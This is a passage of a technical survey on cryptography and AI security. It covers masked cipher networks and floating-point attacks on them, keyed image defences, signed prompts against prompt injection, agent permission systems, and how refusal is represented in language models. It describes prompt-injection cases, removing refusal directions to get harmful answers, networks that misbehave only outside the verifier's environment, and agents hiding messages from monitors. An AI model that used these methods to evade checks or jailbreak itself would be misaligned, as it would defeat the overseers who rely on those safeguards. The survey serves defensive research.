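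1. A steep function rounds each input. STEP(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)) gives 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3.
2. A second function measures how far each input is from being a bit. RECT(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)) is 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, and falls to 0 at 0 and at 1. The sum over all the inputs is the mask.
3. After the cipher has run on the rounded inputs, STEP rounds its outputs too. The network then subtracts the mask from each output and replaces negative results with 0.

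If one input is x and all the others are exact bits, the numbers look like this:

| x | Rounded input | Mask | What an output bit of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The security proof shows that anyone who can query ordinary AES under the same key could work out the network's answer to any real-valued query. If some input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the mask is at least 1 and every output is 0. Otherwise, each input rounds to a definite bit and the cipher gives its normal output for those bits. The network then subtracts a mask that the attacker can calculate without knowing the key. Real-valued queries therefore reveal nothing about the key that ordinary queries don't.

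In benchmarks by Gerault and colleagues, the protection slowed encryption by 2.8% for a single block and by 0.3% for a batch of 10,000.

The protection also works for functions without a secret key, such as checking a digital signature. A network that checks signatures correctly on bits might still accept fractional inputs that no signer produced. With the protection, anyone who finds real numbers that the network accepts can round them to get a valid signature made of bits, so fooling the network is as hard as forging a signature.

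Gerault and colleagues suggest that the method would protect a network's other weights from extraction. That seems plausible only for networks whose inputs should be bits. If an image classifier that reads brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 used the method, it would return zeros for nearly every photograph, because most photographs contain some mid-grey pixels.

### Floating-point rounding

The proof covers exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee found an input value that the protected network fails to turn into a bit. With it, they recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 chosen queries, as many as the key has bits. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried: bfloat16, float16, a 32-bit format and a 64-bit format. Each format has such a value, so higher precision doesn't prevent the attack.

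A simplified example with three-digit decimal arithmetic shows how rounding can cause such a failure. In exact arithmetic, STEP turns 100 into 3 × (99⅔ − 99⅓) = 1, as it should. Rounding to three digits gives 3 × (99.7 − 99.3) = 1.2 instead. The mask should hide any value that isn't a bit, but here it equals 3 × (100 − 99.7 − 99.3 + 99) = 0. So 1.2 enters the cipher, and the mask doesn't hide its effects. With six digits, the same thing happens at 100,000.

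Kim and Lee blocked their attack by clamping every finite input to between 0 and 1 before the rounding step. One way to build the clamp is 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For any large x, the inner subtraction gives a negative number, the outer ReLU turns it into 0, and the result is exactly 1, whereas the original method subtracted one large rounded number from another. The clamp changes neither the cipher nor the proof over exact real numbers.

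Nobody has proved that the clamped network is secure in the arithmetic computers actually use, and Kim and Lee leave the question open. A designer could test the rounding step on all 65,536 values of a 16-bit format, as one tests an S-box, but the mask sums contributions from 128 inputs, which have too many combinations to test.

Robustness guarantees have had the same problem. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a program that uses Lipschitz constants to certify that no small change to an image can alter its label. Its developers had formally verified it, but only for networks that run in exact arithmetic. On normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice.

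Murray then tampered with a network that recognises handwritten digits, adding a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

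An attacker can also exploit rounding to hide bad behaviour from a verifier. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which can't represent 2^24 + 1, but 1 in 64-bit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and misbehave only there. All the verifiers they tested missed the bad behaviour.

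For robustness, Murray found a remedy that works on plain feed-forward networks. It calculates a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs, and certifies an image only if the winning class leads by more than the usual margin plus that limit. Such a limit probably wouldn't be enough to protect a key. A classifier can tolerate a tiny error if the winning class has a large enough lead, but an attacker of the AES network only checks whether two outputs are exactly equal, so even the smallest leak could reveal a key bit.

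### Other designs from 2026

Running AES as ordinary software alongside the network, where every bit is exactly 0 or 1, would be simpler. Gerault and colleagues give several reasons for putting it inside the network, such as letting a model check that a prompt comes from an authorised user, or using fast chips built only to run neural networks.

Weng, Weng and Li (2026), in *A Built-in Crypto Expert for Artificial Intelligence*, combine the two approaches. They use a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token to one or more specialised subnetworks. During training, one subnetwork is a smooth imitation of AES, so gradients can pass through it and the model can learn which tokens to encrypt. After training, they replace the imitation with real AES running on bits, which removes the continuous function that the attacks above rely on.

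Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, studied how large a transformer must be to compute a hash function. They wanted to know whether AI agents could run the cryptography needed to hide messages from people monitoring them. They compiled small versions of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, into network layers, and found that each round takes six layers and that input and output take two more in total. By that formula, the standard 24-round version would need 146 layers, while LLaMA 7B has 32. Their circuits are defined only for bits, so the size formulas don't show whether such a hash function would stay secure on real-valued inputs.

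### Which systems accept continuous inputs

These attacks need inputs that aren't bits, and a text interface may not let users send any. If a cipher network read its bits directly from the token numbers of a user's prompt, every input would be a valid string of bits, and the attacks would fail. This protection would be less certain for a cipher deeper in the model, because its inputs would be activations, which are real numbers that depend on the user's tokens. Still, a user would struggle to find two prompts that gave one activation the values 0.1 and −0.1 respectively and left all the others the same.

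Having to use real tokens also makes ordinary language models harder to attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes gradient-based attacks on text as brittle, because the attacker has to turn the embeddings that the gradients suggest back into real tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found an embedding that kept a model reasoning until it hit its length limit, but the effect disappeared when they substituted the nearest real tokens. For this reason, *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of models that score the steps of an argument, tests sequences of real tokens as well as freely chosen embeddings. But limiting users to tokens doesn't make a model robust, since stronger adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past defences against harmful prompts.

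Images give an attacker much more freedom than text does. An eight-bit pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can take 254 values between the two ends. Some newer models first convert an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but the neural network that does the converting still reads the original pixels. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested a classifier built on one of these converters, UniTok. On a set of easy photographs, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 0.0% when an attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255. Rounding to tokens did not protect the classifier, because small pixel changes could push the converter's output across the boundary between one token and another. Adversarial training of the converter raised accuracy under this attack to as much as 92.1%.

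Some services and research tools accept embeddings directly, which lets an attacker send almost any numbers. Someone who downloads the weights can set any activation to any value, but already has the key. The protective transformation is therefore useful mainly for a model that runs on its owner's servers with a secret key and accepts images, embeddings or other continuous inputs from outside.

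## Secret keys and digital signatures as defences

Running a cipher inside a network doesn't make the rest of the network harder to fool. Other researchers have tried to make a secret key part of the defence. They start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, under which a system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it and knows everything except the key. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system being used".

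The principle works for AES because an AES key is a short random string that its owner can replace at any time. After the replacement, honest users can still encrypt and decrypt as before.

The key in an AI safeguard is less obvious than the key in a cipher. A model's weights may be secret, but the developer can't replace them without retraining, and attacks often transfer from one model to another. A filter's list of forbidden topics isn't a good key either, because changing the list changes what the filter does, and an attacker can discover much of it by asking questions. Researchers have found two better candidates, a secret transformation of the input and a key for signing trusted text.

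### Keyed image classifiers

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed shuffling an image's pixels before classifying it. A secret key determines one fixed shuffle, and the network trains and runs only on shuffled images. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784! possible shuffles, or about 2^6413, so nobody could try them all.

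They tested the idea on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, against an attacker who knew the design and training data but not the key. The table gives error rates on 1,000 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake.

| Data and attack | No key, clean | No key, attacked | Key, clean | Key, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
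| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 1.0% | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast gradient sign | 8.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% |

The cruder fast gradient sign attack did more damage to the keyed classifiers, probably because the smallest change that fools one classifier barely crosses that classifier's boundary and so often fails on another.

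Shuffling the whole image destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. On larger datasets, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that it cut accuracy on clean images to 65.2% for CIFAR-10 and 10.0% for ImageNet. They therefore applied the key within small blocks:

1. Divide the image into blocks of four by four pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each block contains 48 numbers.
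2. Use the key to choose one transformation of 48 numbers, and apply it to every block.
3. Put the blocks back in their original places, and train and run the network on the result.

They tried three transformations. Pixel shuffling reorders the 48 numbers. Bit flipping picks half of them and replaces each value v with 255 − v, so 10 becomes 245. The third also picks half, but encrypts each number with a small Feistel cipher that turns a value from 0 to 255 into one from 0 to 999.

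The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, using a 50-step gradient attack and a guessed key. Attack success is the share of images that the network classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 100% | 73.7% | 100% |
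| Pixel shuffling | 91.8% | 3.3% | 72.4% | 5.7% |
| Bit flipping | 93.4% | 4.6% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Feistel encryption | 92.3% | 2.0% | 72.2% | 3.8% |

Feistel encryption gave 91.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.4% for a fast form of adversarial training. If these figures had held up, the keyed defence would have been far more robust than adversarial training, with almost no loss of accuracy.

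### Guessing part of the key

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried to break their own defence by searching for the key. They started from a random key and swapped two of its entries at a time, keeping a swap if it improved the network's accuracy on a batch of images. This search takes at most 11,280 accuracy checks, far fewer than the roughly 32 trillion possible keys for bit flipping. With the resulting key, attack success against bit flipping rose to 77.8%, but it stayed under 4% against the other two transformations.

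The search works because a partly correct key gives partly correct answers. In AES, a key with one wrong bit produces output as useless as a random key's, so an attacker can't tell that a guess is close. An image transformation can't scramble its input that thoroughly, because the network has to learn from the result.

More keys didn't guarantee more security either. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, bit flipping has about 2^763 keys, yet the ordinary attack succeeded 99% of the time with a wrong key.

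AprilPyone and Kiya also did not test an attacker who can see the model's answers under the correct key. They assumed that no outsider could, so even their query-based attacks used a wrong key. But they suggest using the defence in self-driving cars, which would apply the correct key to every camera image. Anyone who could show such a car pictures and watch its response could run a query attack without knowing that a key existed.

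### The classifier behind the key

Shuffling pixels doesn't change the size of a perturbation. If P is the shuffle, then

‖Px − Px′‖ = ‖x − x′‖,

and bit flipping preserves distances too. So if a small change fools the network on shuffled images, an equally small change to the original image fools the whole system. The network behind the transformation is an ordinary one, trained by gradient descent without adversarial inputs, and there is no reason to expect it to be more robust than any other. The key only hides which changes work, which makes this a form of gradient masking.

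Shuffling pixels with a secret key doesn't hide the function a linear classifier learns. Training on shuffled images produces shuffled weights, and the two shuffles cancel out, so an attacker who trained a classifier on ordinary images would get the same function. Shuffling does change what convolutional networks learn, because they depend on which pixels are neighbours. That may be why attacks transferred poorly in the tests. When AprilPyone and Kiya attacked pixel shuffling through a substitute model trained with a different key, the attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time.

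Feistel encryption doesn't preserve distances, since it can map neighbouring brightness values to values that are far apart. However, it leaves half of the numbers in each block unchanged, and an attacker who knew which half could alter only those numbers.

An independent team at DeepMind then showed how to attack such a defence without finding the key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, assumed, as AprilPyone and Kiya had, that the attacker has the classifier's weights. The attack has four steps:

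1. Freeze the classifier's weights.
2. Put a new trainable function in front of it, in place of the secret transformation.
3. Train that function on ordinary labelled images until the combination classifies them correctly.
4. Compute gradients through the combination, and use the resulting adversarial images on the real system.

The new function only has to turn images into inputs the classifier can use, so it can differ from the secret transformation. The classifier's weights guide the training. Rusu and colleagues report that this approach invalidated an existing keyed defence, and they use block-wise pixel shuffling as their example of why cryptographic principles alone don't prevent efficient attacks.

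Taran and colleagues had already warned that an attacker who saw the transformation's output could easily discover the key or train a replacement for the secret step. They thought hiding this output would prevent such a replacement, but the DeepMind attack doesn't need it.

Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence. It fits a small neural network to each image, starting from secret random values, and gives the classifier that network's activations instead of the pixels. The defence hindered most standard attacks and some adaptive ones, but their new attack was more effective against it than the others, and they explicitly made no claim of robustness. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, described keyed defences as still in their infancy.

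### Signing trusted text

A signing key avoids the main weakness of the image defences because ordinary code can check a signature exactly, without a trained network. Developers could use signatures against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a job applicant's CV. The model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, and may follow either.

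One remedy is to mark the untrusted text. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a 2024 marking method called spotlighting that cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. But an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, so the scheme violates Kerckhoffs's principle. If the mark is a signature, an attacker who knows the whole format still cannot forge it.

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, describes such a system:

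1. The application labels each piece of text with its type, source, time and level of trust.
2. It signs the text and label together with a private key, so that changing either one invalidates the signature.
3. A separate program, the gateway, checks every signature before the model sees anything. If one check fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt.
4. The model receives the labelled text, with an instruction never to follow commands in the untrusted parts.

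Peh tested this on restaurant reviews containing hidden instructions to give a rating of 100. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded without the labels, and none succeeded with the labels and the instruction to respect them. Signing and checking added about two milliseconds per request. Peh works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, which supported the research.

The models stopped these 300 attacks by following the instruction in step 4. The signatures played no part, because none of the attacks tried to forge a label. Labels without signatures would probably have worked just as well here, though Peh didn't test them. In a separate test, the signatures allowed the gateway to reject one forged label. The 300 attacks were also all of one kind, so an attacker who adapted the wording to the labels might succeed more often.

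*A2AS* (2025) proposes a related check that attaches a hash to each prompt. Such a hash authenticates the prompt only if it depends on a secret key, since anyone can compute an ordinary hash.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

A correct label doesn't help if it doesn't change what the model does. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare a model that enforces rules to a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, 100 of them would give a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They recommend that ordinary code, which behaves the same way every time, should limit what the model can do.

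Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, do this for AI agents, which use tools such as search engines and file systems. When an agent turns a user's request into smaller tasks, each task carries a signed record of the request it came from, and its permissions follow two rules:

allowed(task) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(task) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

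A task is therefore allowed only what its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and a ban from any of them applies to every later task. Suppose a user's original request asks for an analysis of sales data and bans access to password files. An injected instruction might lead the agent to search for "auth", list a folder and then open a password file. The first two steps may be permitted, but the code blocks the third, whatever reason the model gives.

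Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but they withheld the details of the evaluation. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose platform the system runs on, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. Detecting one of the six categories, rewording a forbidden request, depends partly on a model that scores how far a task has drifted from the original request, and no cryptographic guarantee covers that score.

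Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, go further and assume that an attacker may control the model completely. In their design, a staff member approves a sequence of instructions in advance and signs the start of it. Each instruction contains a hash of the next, so one signature fixes the entire sequence. A controller written in ordinary code releases one instruction at a time and lets the agent use a tool only if the details match that instruction. If the signed instruction names the recipient of a report, for example, the controller won't let the agent send it to an injected address.

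Weng and colleagues tested the system on several sets of attacks, including some adapted to it. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero, and the agents remained acceptably useful. However, the system doesn't cover agents that choose their own tools and steps as they go.

People often use agents because they are flexible. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue and decides to summarise both. The agent has changed its task because of something it read, as it would under prompt injection, but here the change is helpful. Fixing every step in advance would prevent such changes, so a developer who wants to allow them has to decide which sources the agent may trust. Rajagopalan and Rao say that writing the permissions is their biggest limitation, because the code enforces a bad policy as strictly as a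 good one.

### Authentication and judgement

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed this exact text. To refuse correctly, a model has to judge whether answering would cause harm, which the signature doesn't show. For example, if a logged-in user signs a message asking how to forge a prescription, the model should refuse even though the signature is valid and the text is unaltered.

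Weng and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents, authentication establishes who is acting but not which action that person has authorised. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) extends this point to tools. A signature can show that a file-deletion tool came from its real developer, but an attacker can still use the genuine tool to delete the wrong files.

A signature also doesn't make a statement true. In a digital investigation, a suspect might leave a false note on a phone for an AI system to read, and a signature could prove only that the note came from that phone. Defences that look for hidden instructions would miss the note too, because it contains only a claim. However, such claims don't always mislead AI systems. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which comments falsely stating that code had passed an audit didn't significantly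 change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

Permissions can replace some of this judgement when the harm comes from an action. For example, code can stop an agent from sending money to an unapproved account even if the model has been fooled. Permissions can't prevent harm that lies in the answer, because a chatbot needs no special permission to write text. Something has to judge the content of the request or the answer. For open-ended text, that is usually a trained model, which may also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

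Who sent a request can still affect whether a model should answer it. A developer might allow detailed answers about computer viruses only for verified security researchers, and a digital signature could show that a request came from one of them. The developer would still have to decide which questions to restrict, and the model would have to recognise those questions.

### Should developers keep safeguards secret?

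Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since an attacker must first work out what it does, but they object to relying on secrecy. Secrecy doesn't remove a flaw, and a hidden design gets less outside scrutiny, so its owner may not learn of the flaw until someone exploits it. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people actually study the system and its developers fix the flaws those people find.

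The case for secrecy is stronger for AI safeguards than for ciphers. Publishing the design of AES doesn't weaken its protection, which depends on a secret key. Most trained safeguards have no key, so publishing a filter's weights gives every attacker white-box access. A flaw in a safeguard may also take longer to fix, since it could require retraining, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

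Secrecy is weak protection for a safeguard that millions of people can query. Attackers can learn about it from its answers, build a substitute and share the attacks that work. Secrecy also makes a developer's claims hard to check. For example, outsiders cannot judge the 100% detection rate that Rajagopalan and Rao report without knowing which attacks they tried.

Security researchers often handle this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, give the owner time to fix it and then publish. AI developers could do the same with successful attacks. They could also keep a filter's weights and exact settings private while giving outside testers full access. The testers would then measure the filter's strength against an attacker who knows how it works, which is the most important part of Kerckhoffs's principle for a safeguard without a key.

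## Refusal: how it is represented and attempts to spread it out

Even with signatures and permissions in place, a chatbot usually has to judge which requests to refuse. Since 2024, researchers studying the internals of open models have found that this decision often depends on a small, easily located part of the model. A cipher designer would call that a serious weakness, and several groups have tried to train models that spread refusal across more of the model.

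### Estimating a refusal direction

One can think of a token's activations at a given layer as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are activations, often a few thousand. To estimate a refusal direction, researchers give the model some harmful prompts and some harmless ones, record the activations just before it starts to answer, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful prompts) − mean(harmless prompts)

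Suppose a layer had only two activations, and two harmful prompts gave (4, 1) and (6, 3) while two harmless ones gave (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages would be (5, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference, r, would be (4, 0). Only the first activation distinguishes the two groups, and the halfway point between its averages is 3. A new prompt with activations (5, 9) would fall on the harmful side because its first activation is above 3.

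In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one such direction largely governs refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) notes that the finding covered 13 chat models. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Removal had little effect on most tests of general ability, according to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025).

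The same thing happens in models that aren't transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) covers four designs that carry information between tokens in different ways. A rotation that aligns one model's activations with another's also transfers the refusal direction, which then controls refusal in the second model. The effect was weaker in one design.

### One direction or several?

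The 2024 finding combines two claims. The first is that refusal is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of activations largely determines whether the model refuses. The second is that a single set of weights is enough. Later work has mostly challenged the second.

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent instead of averages to search for directions that control refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found "concept cones" with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights, and directions throughout the cone control refusal. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

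They also found that removing one of two perpendicular directions can change how strongly the other appears in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They then searched for directions without this side effect and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal more than removing the difference-of-means direction did. Refusal in these models therefore seems to consist of several linear signals, which the rest of the network can combine nonlinearly.

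A difference of means also can't separate a harm signal from a refusal signal, since models refuse most of the harmful prompts used to compute it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction slightly later. They also showed that a prompt can activate one without the other.

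Ifebi and colleagues looked for such cases in 18 languages, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmful requests in 80% of the test conditions for the languages with the most training data, but in only 31% for a group of languages with less. A linear classifier could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the model's activations in that second group, so its activations represented harm even though the refusal signal was too weak to trigger a refusal. Harm and refusal may therefore each be represented linearly without one reliably leading to the other.

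The refusal direction can also vary with language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one at layer 30, while the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir signal peaked later, around layers 35 to 40.

Models also decline requests for other reasons, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. But adding any of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Rates this high can hardly differ, but Joad and colleagues report that the trade-off was also similar across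 directions at weaker settings. The wording of the refusals did vary, with some directions producing short expressions of confusion and others producing warnings about illegality or harm.

They explain this with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers. The 11 directions draw on a shared core of features and on others specific to a topic or style. On this account, the many refusal directions all act as a single control on how much the model refuses.

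*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) reaches a compatible result for safety refusals. One dimension is enough to control them, and several different directions work about equally well. Even five dimensions weren't enough to control refusals in general.

Larger models that reason at length before answering may need more. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, measured how often Qwen 3 models gave harmful answers after losing one, three or five refusal directions:

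| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing random directions from the two largest models had no effect, so this isn't just the result of damaging the model. However, most of the evidence comes from one model family, and Winninger warns that the scores depend on which model judges the answers and the instructions it gets.

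These results can be reconciled if any one of several directions can trigger refusal, but stopping it requires removing them all. Joad and colleagues mostly report the effect of adding one direction, while Winninger reports the effect of removing several. This explanation fits the larger models better than the small ones, in which removing a single direction is often enough to stop refusal.

### What a cipher designer would recommend

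Suppose a weighted sum of activations correctly predicted 98% of a model's decisions to refuse or comply, and the two were equally common. Its correlation, in the sense used in linear cryptanalysis, would be 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96, while the upper limit on the correlation of a four-round linear trail in AES is 2^−75. A cipher designer would recommend removing any good linear approximation to refusal and making sure that no small part of the model implements refusal on its own.

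The first recommendation conflicts with how language models produce text. A model computes the score of each possible next token t from its final activations h:

score(t) = w_t · h + b_t

If refusals start with "I" and other answers start with "Sure", the choice between them depends on the difference between the two words' scores. This difference is (w_I − w_Sure) · h plus a constant, which is linear in h. The earlier layers would therefore have to undo any mixing of the information before the last layer, like the classifier that encrypted its input and then decrypted it.

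A linear signal is also useful to defenders, because a monitoring program can read it. A decision can depend on a weighted sum and still be fairly stable, as the majority function is. So linearity alone doesn't show that a model is easy to attack with prompts.

The second recommendation is easier to follow, at least partly, but how much it helps depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who has downloaded a model can edit its weights or activations to remove a refusal direction directly, while an attacker who can only write prompts has to find words that keep the refusal signal low. Most work on spreading refusal out assumes an attacker who can edit the model, but users of a hosted chatbot can normally only write prompts.

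### Stable rank and varied openings

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures how concentrated refusal is in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The calculation starts with the activations for each harmful prompt and subtracts the average for harmless prompts. The results form a matrix with one row per prompt, whose singular values show how far the rows extend in a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is

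(sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value).

For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the sum of squares divided by the largest square is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.03. For 5, 5, 5 and 5, it is (25 + 25 + 25 + 25)/25 = 4. The sums of squares are almost equal, at 103 and 100, but removing the largest direction takes away 97% of the first and 25% of the second.

With 60 prompts, the stable rank in OLMo was around 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. Labunets attributes this partly to how refusals begin. Training a model to start its answer with "I" pushes its final activations in the direction that raises the score of "I". If every refusal in the training data starts that way, all the examples push in roughly the same direction.

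The stable rank of the openings alone is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. If 80 refusals all start with "I", it is 1. If half do, it is 2, however varied the rest are. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16. Adding a few unusual refusals to thousands of standard ones would therefore change the stable rank very little.

Labunets first compared sets of 80 harmful prompts on an unchanged model. Sets whose recorded refusals had more varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction had a somewhat smaller effect. But the prompts in those sets may also have been more varied, which could explain the difference.

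A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was again higher, and removing the direction reduced refusals less.

This change to training data takes little effort, and the explanation for it is clear. But the experiment used one small model, artificial refusals and an attacker who removes only one direction. It didn't test attacks that remove several directions or that use prompts, and the main experiments didn't measure any loss of general ability. Labunets doesn't consider varied refusals a complete defence.

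### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, try to make a model keep refusing harmful requests when its main refusal direction is removed. Their method, DeepRefusal, estimates the direction once and then fine-tunes the model to refuse these requests while removing the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. To lower the training loss, the model has to produce refusals in some other way.

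Ordinary refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue it. DeepRefusal therefore also trains the model to refuse even after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

Xie and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The third column of figures covers attacks in which a program searches for extra text that makes the model comply. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, disrupt the activations associated with harmful answers.

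| Training | Direction removed | Harmful answer already begun | Optimised text added | Unfamiliar prompt format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 86.8 | 24.0 | 87.1 |
| Extra refusal training | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| The same, with begun answers | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| The same, with random removal | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 or less |
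| Circuit breakers | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 45.7 |

Random removal on its own gave complete protection against someone who removes the direction. It also helped greatly with unfamiliar prompt formats, but half of the attacks with optimised text still succeeded. So a model can resist editing and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The success rate of optimised-text attacks fell to 2% only when Xie and colleagues combined the two kinds of training, and that figure comes from only 100 prompts.

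DeepRefusal's results were less consistent on other models. On Llama 2 7B, removing the refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time, down from 90.4% before DeepRefusal. On Mistral 7B, 73.5% of attacks with an unfamiliar format still succeeded, compared with 86.5% on the original model and 15.4% with circuit breakers.

DeepRefusal hardly changed Llama 3's score on a test of general knowledge (63.8% to 63.6%), but it lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 72.4% and its conversation rating from 6.89 to 5.94. The model also refused 29% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training and 16.5% with circuit breakers.

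Removing the refusal direction more often makes the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. With a removal probability of 0.3, Llama 3 refused 23.5% of the harmless prompts, and 73.5% of attacks that removed the direction succeeded. At 0.5, it refused 28.5% of the harmless prompts and 3.3% of the attacks succeeded. At 1, it refused 49.5% and no attacks succeeded. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model being more likely to refuse in general.

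A later test by a competing group found a larger side effect. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gave Llama 3 8B 100 harmless prompts. The model refused 5% of them without a defence and 48% with DeepRefusal.

### Safety neurons

Refusal can also be concentrated in particular neurons, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call safety neurons. They cite several studies in which removing these neurons, typically 1% to 5% of a model's total, largely disabled its refusals but did little harm to its other abilities.

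Their remedy resembles DeepRefusal, but it switches off neurons instead of a direction:

1. Identify the neurons whose activity differs most between closely matched harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Switch off the most important ones, and train the rest of the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers.
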